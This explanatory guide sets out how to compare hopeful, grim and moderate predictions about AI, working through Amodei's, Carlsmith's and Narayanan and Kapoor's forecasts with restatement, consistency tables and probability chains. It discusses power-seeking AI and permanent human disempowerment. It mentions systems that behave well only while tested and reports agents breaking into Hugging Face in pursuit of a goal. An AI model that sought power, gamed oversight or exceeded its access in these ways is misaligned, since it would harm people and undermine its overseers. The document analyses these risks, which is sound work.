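# How to compare utopian and dystopian predictions about AI and decide which merit attention

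## What is being compared, and what possible, plausible and probable mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the development of computer systems that can do tasks which normally take human intelligence. Most predictions about it are modest, such as that hospitals will read scans faster or that firms will hire fewer translators. A utopian prediction is a claim that AI will bring a very large and lasting improvement in human life, such as the end of most disease or of scarcity. A dystopian prediction is a claim that AI will bring a very large and lasting harm, up to human extinction. Calling a prediction utopian or dystopian does not imply that it is false or poorly supported. Both kinds go beyond anything that people can yet observe, and people may be tempted to believe whichever suits their temperament.

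Hopes and fears about AI often come in pairs. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
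| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

Control links the two columns of hopes and fears. A machine that does all the work means ease for people who still decide what it does and share in the proceeds, and obsolescence for people who do neither. News of more capable machines therefore strengthens both the hope and the fear, and is not by itself evidence for one over the other.

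People are often both optimistic and worried about AI. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, while 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least about a dozen researchers must have given both answers. The sample is small, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found a similar mixture among Americans, who were optimistic about AI's effect on science and worried about its effect on jobs.

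### Three predictions

The hopeful example comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His prediction assumes a system he calls "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and it can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment, and it runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but his prediction covers only what happens once it exists. In the five to ten years after that, he expects biology and medicine to make the progress that human researchers would have made in 50 to 100 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

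Amodei estimates that about one discovery a year matters so much that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. Very few researchers make such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and that much more of it could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He is still very sceptical of squeezing 100 years of progress into one, because he thinks some obstacles would remain even with far more intelligence. Cells grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and good data are scarce.

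The results he expects include prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years. But the essay describes a world in which "everything goes right", and he calls its contents guesses and admits that he used no rigorous methodology to produce the list of cures.

The grim example is that misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity. A misaligned system is one whose objectives lead it to behave in ways that its makers did not intend. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked the idea out for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for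 those plans. His argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it, and all of which have to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would seek it and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion in total.
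5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The argument rests mostly on the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner has a reason to want it whatever its final aim. This is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. Philosophers still dispute instrumental convergence, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument's premises before noting many ways to object. Carlsmith himself put the chance that every step of his overall argument holds at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in May 2022, and called his estimate "highly-unstable".

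Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their colleague Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that it "would go catastrophically wrong". Carlsmith gives a probability and a date for an outcome that people might conceivably live through, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict near-certain death if superintelligence is built, without saying when that will be. Evidence against one of these claims may therefore not count against the other.

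The moderate example is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They offer it as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. They predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, that people and organisations will stay in control, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

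Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly because a new method must first be turned into a product, people must adopt it, and organisations must rearrange themselves around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos did little for productivity, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor call their picture the "median outcome" and attach no probabilities to it. They do commit to two predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

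Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view is "moderate" in the size and speed of the change they expect. That does not make it more likely to be right, and they don't claim that it does. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, disputes six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, beginning with the claim that AI will diffuse slowly.

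### Possible, plausible, probable

In ordinary use, the meanings of "possible", "plausible" and "probable" overlap. Amodei writes in one list that cutting cancer by 95% or more "seems possible" and in another that most mental illness "can probably be cured", and he presents both lists as what to expect. A researcher who told Cybernews that a catastrophe was "somewhat plausible" might have meant almost anything short of certainty. This section therefore defines each word, using the example of a commuter wondering about tomorrow's 8:10 train.

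A claim is possible if it contradicts neither logic nor anything we know. For example, it is possible that the driver will win the lottery tonight and not turn up, even though we have no evidence for it.

A claim is plausible if some evidence or a worked-out mechanism supports it, but nobody can give it a reliable probability. Suppose a storm has just stripped the trees along the railway line. Wet leaves make train wheels slip, so the commuter has a reason to expect a delay but can't reliably estimate how likely it is.

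A claim is probable if it is more likely than not, or if it comes with a stated likelihood that has a defensible basis. If the 8:10 train ran late on 14 of the last 20 working days, it will probably run late tomorrow. The second half of the definition stretches normal English. If the operator cancelled the train on 5 of the last 200 days, a cancellation tomorrow is unlikely, but the claim that it has a 2.5% chance still counts as probable because the figure is based on past cancellations.

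Evidence can move a claim from one class to another. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) imagines a man whose friend warns him that cigarettes can kill him. The man replies that he has read the same warning about eggs, meat and milk in the newspapers, and he cannot give up everything. The friend then tells him that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. The first warning was a mere possibility argument, which draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that something could happen. The second is based on a frequency, so the comparison with eggs is no longer an adequate reply.

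### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Few large predictions about AI allow that move, and Hansson explains well why. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. Risk analysts come close to this when they estimate how often a chemical causes cancer. Under uncertainty, people still know the possible outcomes but know their probabilities only roughly or not at all. Before a trial, for example, a new drug may work, fail or do harm, and nobody has dependable odds. Under great uncertainty, people may also not know what their options are, what consequences could follow, whether they can rely on the experts, or how they should value the results.

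Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of very small devices. Its critics feared that self-replicating machines would replace the human race, and its enthusiasts promised that it would eradicate major diseases. He thought both predictions involved great uncertainty, for the same reasons. He also noticed that each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

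AI fits his description well. The options are unsettled, and even the choice of whether to build superintelligence remains open, since Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has urged the industry to rethink whether it is inevitable. The consequences are hard to predict, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. The experts contradict each other, and Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND complains, in Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?*, that some predictions of extinction rest on so many unverifiable assumptions that the discussion begins to resemble one about faith. Even the values are unsettled, as Carlsmith declines to assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

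Stating a probability does not turn great uncertainty into risk. Anybody can state how confident they are, and Carlsmith defends doing so by arguing that people who try to influence the future are betting on it anyway. But his own estimate roughly doubled in thirteen months, and two careful people with the same evidence can differ by far more than that. How useful such estimates are is still disputed.

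Not everything about AI belongs in Hansson's last class. Unlike nanorobots in 2005, AI systems exist, and researchers can measure how well a given model does a task or how often it breaks its instructions in a test. Great uncertainty arises as predictions move beyond such measurements to machines that nobody has built and how whole societies would respond to them.

### Why the question presses in late 2026

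Governments are now making choices that depend on these predictions, before anyone can see which will come true. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* recounts how, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing a testing goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, and that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Amodei, who wrote the hopeful example, then called for slower development. A month later, Stephen Messer's *The death of humanity* (2026) told Fortune readers that humanity would not die and that "the most magical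 age in human history" was coming. In November Wang announced that "superintelligence is arriving", and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded with a demand for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. President Trump has preferred a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies screen new models before release, as TVW notes. In an essay the Berkman Klein Center presents as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set out the downsides of drastic measures.

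### The steps of the comparison

Each prediction, whether hopeful, grim or moderate, goes through the same steps:

1. Restate it as separate claims that somebody could check.
2. Test whether those claims fit together.
3. Compare them with what is already known.
4. Grade the evidence that its supporters offer.
5. Look for evidence that they leave out.
6. Weigh any date or probability attached to it.
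7. Decide how much attention it merits.

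## Restating a prediction as claims that can be checked

The first step in judging a prediction is to rewrite it as separate statements, each of which could turn out to be false. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to test because it fits almost any future, from one where doctors merely write their letters faster to one where nobody dies of cancer.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement is falsifiable if some observation could show it is wrong, so people who believe it expect to see different things from people who don't. For example, to examine a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, they split its forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge each one separately.

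### Four types of prediction and six methods

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing for human in conversation by 2000.
- Scenarios describe what will follow if certain conditions hold, for example that AI with human-level ability would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy.
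- Plans claim that a particular route will lead to a goal, for example that people can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements cover problems with some or all approaches to AI, including claims that AI is impossible, and claims about the field as a whole.

The evidence that would refute a prediction depends on the prediction's type. Amodei's hopeful prediction is a scenario, because it covers only the years after powerful AI arrives. If nobody has built powerful AI by 2040, his scenario will still be untested. Carlsmith's grim prediction is an outcome with a date. He chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see it confirmed or falsified. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a scenario that is hard to check, because nobody would survive to confirm it. Narayanan and Kapoor's moderate forecast combines an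 outcome, that AI will transform economies over decades, with a metastatement, that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

The scheme also lists six methods by which people arrive at predictions.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out a result from its causes | Amodei: talent is scarce, so more of it would speed up discovery |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without explaining it | Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip |
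| Outside view | Groups the case with similar past cases | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will spread as electricity did |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts to what could or must happen | Carlsmith: power helps with almost any objective |
| Expert judgement | Uses experience to fill gaps in the argument | Amodei on biology, where he has worked |
| Non-expert judgement | Fills the gaps without relevant experience | Amodei on economic development, where he calls himself an "informed amateur" |

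Most predictions combine several methods, which affects how a reader should treat a weak step. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an expert's judgement may be the best available way to fill a gap in an argument. They don't allow this for non-experts, whose predictions are only as good as the reasons given for them. They also warn that people often use the outside view without noticing and rarely explain why their chosen cases belong together.

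### Finding the part that could be false

Some sweeping claims contain a much smaller one that somebody could test. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a result by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that AI is impossible. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can build a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true but the system can't prove it. Lucas argued that a machine could therefore never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, whereas a person supposedly can.

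It is hard to see how anyone could test Lucas's conclusion, because he set no limit on what a machine could do. A machine might diagnose patients and run companies without affecting his argument. Armstrong and colleagues look at the intuition behind the argument, which seems to be that self-referential sentences cause trouble for anyone building an AI. From this they extract the prediction "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". Researchers could test that by giving AI systems puzzles about their own statements.

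Their other example is a proof by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the proof doesn't rule out AI, though it seems to at first. We can learn almost nothing from it about what will happen.

A claim narrowed in this way is more likely to be true, but we learn less about the future from it. Evidence for the narrower claim also doesn't carry over to the original. For example, if AI systems turned out to be hopeless at puzzles about themselves, that would not show that AI is impossible.

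The rewriting also has to be fair. Armstrong and colleagues mention the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's list of tricks for winning arguments, which begins with stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. They recommend finding the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim before asking whether it is true. They don't think that version has to be abandoned if the person who made the claim rejects it. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. An opponent might distort this by stretching it to "everyone is about to die", and a sympathiser might distort it by shrinking it to "superintelligence could be dangerous".

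### Exposing hidden assumptions

A hidden assumption is a premise that a prediction depends on but does not state. Lucas's argument assumes that a real computer program is more like a perfect reasoner, which instantly knows everything that follows from its rules, than like a person. No program or person is a perfect reasoner, and people cope well enough with inconsistent beliefs. Anyone judging Lucas's argument should therefore ask whether its assumption holds. Armstrong and colleagues observe that when hidden assumptions go unexamined, rival experts don't address each other's arguments, and their audience sides with whomever it admires. A reader may attribute an assumption to a forecaster who never consciously made it, because the aim is to find the real point of disagreement.

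One way to find such assumptions is to separate "could" from "would". In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop drives to protect themselves and gain resources, even if their only goal was to play chess well. Armstrong and colleagues think he gave strong evidence that an AI *could* develop these drives, since resources do help a machine win at chess. The claim that an AI very probably *would* develop them needs more support. Many people, though intelligent, turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. Omohundro's stronger claim therefore assumes either that advanced AI would have different motives from these people, or that they too would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues found no real evidence in his paper for either assumption. The stronger claim also assumes that AI systems would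 want resources badly enough to sacrifice everything else for them.

Both the hopeful and the grim example leave a gap between what could happen and what will. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that capable planners have an incentive to gain power, but they may not act on it. Amodei first guesses that powerful AI "could" raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, but a few paragraphs later his basic prediction is that AI "will" allow biologists to compress a century of progress into a decade or less.

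The restatement should also leave out the reader's opinion of the forecaster. People who admire someone for one quality tend to credit that person with others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody else wrote the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the argument then looks better or worse, the reader has been judging the author. This test is useful for a prediction by the head of an AI company. Amodei worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI, but his premises would be the same whoever had written them.

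### The hopeful prediction in six premises

The dates and figures below are Amodei's, but most of the observable signs are this report's examples of what someone could look for.

1. Somebody builds powerful AI, in 2026 at the earliest. The sign is an AI system that completes research projects lasting weeks without help, and whose results specialists rate above their own. (Shared premise.)
2. People run it in millions of copies and let it direct research. The sign is laboratories in which AI chooses most of the experiments and tells staff or robots to carry them out. (Shared premise.)
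3. The AI does what people want, and nobody uses it to cause a disaster. The sign is years of widespread use in which any accidents stay small enough for people to correct.
4. The extra talent raises the number of major biological discoveries from about one a year to ten or more. The sign is a count by biologists who agreed beforehand on what a major discovery is.
5. New treatments get through clinical trials in about a year. The sign is the time between the first human trial of a drug and its approval.
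6. The treatments reach patients, and deaths from infections and cancer collapse within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival. If it arrived in 2026, national death statistics should show this between 2031 and 2036.

The premise that AI does what people want is easy to miss. Amodei states it but, unlike the other premises, doesn't argue for it. He describes a world in which everything goes right, and remarks in brackets that unaligned AI would take the discussion back to risks. He does defend the premise about trials, arguing that much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. When something works very well, regulators approve it faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which they approved in nine months.

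His prediction of a 150-year lifespan can be checked against death rates. Waiting for someone to turn 150 wouldn't test his timetable, because anyone who did so by 2036 would have to be about 140 today. But statisticians calculate life expectancy from the current death rate at each age, and if AI had made such lifespans possible, those rates would fall long before anyone turned 150.

### The grim prediction in five premises

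Carlsmith's argument needs less rewriting, because he had already numbered its steps. The signs, apart from his damage figure, are again only examples.

1. By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable systems that plan and understand the uses of power. The sign is the same kind of unaided, weeks-long project, in fields such as engineering or military strategy. (Shared premise.)
2. People have strong reasons to build and deploy these systems, and do so. The sign is companies and governments giving them control of budgets, software and equipment. (Shared premise.)
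3. Systems free of unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that have it. The sign is developers repeatedly finding power-seeking in systems that had passed their checks.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. The sign is the damage itself.
5. By 2070, this leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power. The sign is a series of failed attempts to switch the systems off or take back what they control.

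The premise about damage is the most useful for an observer, because it includes a figure and people could still act after seeing it come true. "Much harder" has no such figure. Carlsmith says he would like several of his concepts to be more precise, and warns readers that they could be misleading. Nobody could observe that a loss of power was permanent. His final step, that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, is a value judgement, so no measurement could settle it.

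Carlsmith himself points out one doubtful assumption. People who fear advanced AI often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He replies that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

Two fair-minded people can restate the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces 2070 with "the not-too-distant future", which sets no date by which the prediction could be proved wrong. It also replaces Carlsmith's claim that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. The new claim is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. This is easier to check because one clear case would confirm it, but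 that case would not show that safe systems are much harder to build. The review also adds the premise that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well only while its makers are testing it.

### Why evidence for a shared premise favours neither side

Both lists begin with people building very capable AI and deploying it widely. The thresholds differ slightly. Amodei requires better-than-Nobel ability in most relevant fields, while Carlsmith requires it only in some fields that confer power, so an AI with brilliant strategic ability but no knowledge of biology might meet only Carlsmith's definition. Still, most news of a more capable model supports both predictions.

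In a made-up example, powerful AI arrives in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. Of those 20, 10 match the hopeful prediction, 5 match the grim one and 5 match neither. Researchers then discover that powerful AI is twice as likely to arrive as they had thought, so it arrives in 40 of the 100 futures. If nothing else has changed, 20 futures now match the hopeful prediction and 10 match the grim one. Both predictions have become twice as likely, but the hopeful one is still twice as likely as the grim one.

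Amodei has used the same premise to describe both the benefits and the risks of AI. In 2024 he imagined a "country of geniuses" that would cure diseases. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of AI, he asked readers to imagine such a country appearing in about 2027, with 50 million people far more capable than any Nobel laureate. He also cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the model Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. This estimate is some evidence that the country of geniuses is coming, but not of what it would do.

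Sometimes one piece of evidence bears on several premises. Very fast progress might leave developers too little time to make their systems safe, which would favour the grim prediction. But a high test score doesn't establish this, so anyone who believes it has to argue for it separately.

The two predictions differ most directly on whether AI systems will do what people want, and whether people can correct them when they don't. Other evidence affects only one prediction. If drug trials continued to take many years, the hopeful prediction would fail, but the grim one would be no more likely. Both could come true, with cures in the 2030s and a loss of control in the 2060s, although the improvement would not last.

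Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to come after invention, so a more capable model would be only weak evidence by itself against their forecast. Rapid adoption across whole industries would be much stronger evidence.

### What forecasters leave unstated

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two databases of journal articles, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and articles that dealt with the subject only in passing, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

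Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through its victories at games such as chess, and inferred general ability from success at narrow tasks. Many tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, often without explaining how this would happen. Authors often moved from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, without defining it well. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics on which any future AI will depend. Bareis and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist for readers, which includes checking whether an author equates machines with humans and considers economic and material limits.

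Their findings are useful, but they rarely say how many of the 81 papers made a given assumption. They also left out books, reports and blogs, which they note dominate this debate. They conclude that the predicted futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories. This goes further than their evidence, since an assumption can be unstated and still be true. Carlsmith's argument, for example, requires AI to plan and to understand what power is good for, but not to be conscious.

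The checklist also covers whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Such interests matter when a reader decides whether to trust a judgement that the author has not backed up. They don't change what the author claimed, so considering them is consistent with the advice to imagine a different author.

A similar review of utopian texts might well find similar gaps. Amodei compares AI with Nobel laureates and calls it a "virtual biologist", so he too measures machines against people. He does better on material limits, discussing slow experiments, poor data and the laws of physics, and noting that the computing clusters planned for about 2027 could run millions of copies of the AI. When he discusses biology, however, he mentions access to the new treatments only briefly, as one of the problems that success would bring. One careful essay can't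 show what 81 papers would contain. For a fair comparison, reviewers would have to search the same databases for articles about AI ending disease or scarcity, and ask the same questions of them.

Readers might also look for the assumption of "solvability", which the data scientist Micah Melling describes in AI and Faith's *A Guide to Reading AI Speculative Pieces* as the belief that people will solve whatever problem stands in the way. His example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, which forecasters may expect somebody to solve within a few years. Both the hopeful and the grim prediction assume that developers will overcome the obstacles to very capable AI, but only the hopeful one assumes that they will also make it safe. These assumptions aren't absurd, but each needs an argument.

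### How a restatement goes wrong

Restating a prediction doesn't help if the new version keeps the vague terms of the original. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a predicted "Omega point" in 2040, which readers couldn't recognize without studying the paper. Even a careful definition can include a test that is hard to judge. Amodei defines powerful AI so that readers know when his 5 to 10 years begin, but one of his tests is that it can write extremely good novels. Coombes, in *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, doubts that it will, and critics could disagree for decades about whether it had. Proving unsolved mathematical theorems, another of Amodei's tests, would mark the start of the period more clearly.

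People also turn conditional claims into forecasts. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that AI could double human lifespans in as little as 5 to 10 years "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). He attached two more conditions, that AI can fit a century of progress in biology into that time and that a century of progress without AI would double lifespans. midian182's TechSpot article, *Anthropic CEO says AI could double human lifespan within a decade*, summarized this as a claim that AI "will help double human lifespans" in that period. The headline kept "could", but the summary omitted all three conditions.

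Dates can also change when a prediction is repeated. Shimabukuro (2026), writing with help from ChatGPT, assessed Amodei's medical predictions against a window of roughly 2028 to 2033. Amodei expected the progress to take 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived, so that window would require powerful AI to have arrived in 2023, before he wrote his essay. His own fast timetable was 7 to 12 years from October 2024, or about 2031 to 2036, so a reader who used the earlier window could declare him wrong three years too soon.

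Caricature is harder to spot, because it often keeps the forecaster's own words. Amodei wrote that people who reach a lifespan of 150 might gain enough time to live as long as they want, and Coombes quotes him as adding that "there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". Reporting this as a promise of immortality makes it easier to mock. Saying that Carlsmith predicts AI will kill everyone is also a caricature, since he warns of a loss of power that people might survive, and thinks it more likely than not that it won't happen.

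## Checking whether the parts fit together

A prediction's conclusion may not follow from its premises, its premises may contradict each other, or the premises may be much less likely together than each one seems alone. A reader can find these faults without examining the evidence, so it makes sense to look for them early.

### Does the conclusion follow?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. You can test this by imagining that every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If this involves no contradiction, the argument is missing a step.

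Carlsmith's conclusion clearly follows from his last two steps. If AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070, and if that would be an existential catastrophe, then an existential catastrophe happens by 2070. The four earlier steps describe how this might come about, and they matter because they affect how likely it is.

Amodei's argument needs another premise. He expects AI to make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and concludes that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But he credits such discoveries with only "more than half" of all progress. If they account for exactly half and the other half continues at its old pace, progress would be 5.5 times as fast as before (half of 10 plus half of 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is near the bottom of his range. To reach 100 years in ten, routine research would have to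 speed up too, or major discoveries would have to become much more than ten times as frequent. Amodei may well believe that routine research would speed up, since AI that runs laboratories would probably have that effect, but it is a separate claim. The claim that another century of ordinary research would have eliminated most cancer is also separate.

An argument can also seem valid because a key word changes meaning partway through. Carlsmith guards against this by explaining how he uses the word "incentive". If people want tables, and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, then in his sense there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof one. So when he writes that people will have strong incentives to build AI that plans and understands power, he doesn't mean that anybody wants it to seize power. A critic who objects that nobody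 would want that is using the word in a different sense.

The word "aligned" is harder to use consistently. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. He is much less sure how hard it is to build one that won't do so in the circumstances it actually meets, where people can limit its abilities and watch what it does. His argument depends on this second, easier standard. If a model misbehaves under bizarre conditions in a laboratory test, it fails the harder standard, but showing that it fails the easier one takes further argument.

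### Can the parts be true together?

Futures researchers, who study how societies might develop, use a method called cross-consistency assessment to check the parts of a scenario against each other. They list the factors that matter, give each a few possible values, and test every pair of values. They then discard any scenario that contains two values that can't both hold.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used this method to imagine the Earth a thousand years from now. They wanted examples of what technology on a distant planet might look like to astronomers. For their first matrix they chose three factors:

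- The economy has either scarcity or plenty.
- Political power belongs to one ruler, to a few, to everyone or to nobody.
- Society is either hierarchical or distributed, meaning that people deal with each other mostly as equals.

These values make 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 scenarios, which contain 20 pairs of values. The researchers scored each pair from 0 to 3 for consistency and kept those that scored 2 or 3. Rule by one person doesn't fit a society of equals, for example, so they struck out that pair and both scenarios that contained it. They struck out 8 of the 20 pairs, which left three scenarios. Two combined scarcity with a hierarchy, one under a single ruler and the other under a few. The third combined plenty with rule by everyone and a society of equals.

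Testing pairs saves a lot of work when there are many factors. A second matrix, about technology, had 360 combinations but only 113 pairs. Haqq-Misra and colleagues struck out 50 of those pairs, which left 11 scenarios. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft arguments for and against each pair. Claude's drafts saved time but contained some mistakes, and the researchers decided every case themselves.

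Their scoring is risky for judging disputed predictions because they struck out pairs that seemed unlikely as well as pairs that were contradictory. None of their three remaining scenarios combines plenty with a single ruler. Yet a dictator could rule a very rich society without contradiction, and that is close to the fear that AI will give its owners power over everyone else. Someone who finds a prediction far-fetched could use such scores to reject it while appearing only to apply logic. For hopes and fears about AI, it is safer to strike out only contradictions and leave unlikely combinations for the later steps.

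The table below does this for the hopeful and the grim example. It covers one decade after very capable AI arrives and three factors with two values each.

| | People keep power | People lose power for good | A century of medical progress | Ordinary medical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All AI does what people want** | Fits | Contradiction | Fits | Fits |
| **Some AI seeks power in unintended ways** | Fits if people contain it | Fits | Fits | Fits |
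| **People keep power** | | | Fits | Fits |
| **People lose power for good** | | | Fits, for example if the cures come first | Fits |

Only one of the 12 pairs is a contradiction. In Carlsmith's argument, people lose power because AI seeks it in ways nobody intended, which can't happen if all AI does what people want. He leaves out the case where people choose to share power. Removing that contradictory pair rules out two of the eight combinations. Both predictions remain, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people keep power and medicine improves at roughly its ordinary pace.

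One of the other scenarios whose parts fit together gets little attention. In it, some AI systems seek power, people contain them, and medicine still makes a century's worth of progress. A single case of misbehaving AI therefore doesn't refute the hopeful prediction.

Two parts of a prediction can also be consistent and still need explaining. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI working far faster than people, who can still catch its mistakes. He needs to explain how people would keep up. Carlsmith imagines AI doing more than $1 trillion of damage and people still failing to stop it, so he needs to explain why such a warning would not be enough.

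### Multiplying the premises

Even when the premises fit together, they may not be likely to all come true. Suppose the 8:10 train is late on 70% of days, and that on those days our commuter misses her connection half the time. The chance that the train is late and she misses her connection is 70% × 50% = 35%. This is the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second figure has to be her chance of missing the connection *when the train is late*, which is higher than her chance on an average day. In a longer chain, each figure has to be the chance of that step happening if all the earlier steps have already happened.

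Carlsmith did this for his six premises in 2021.

| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable, planning AI | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
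| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

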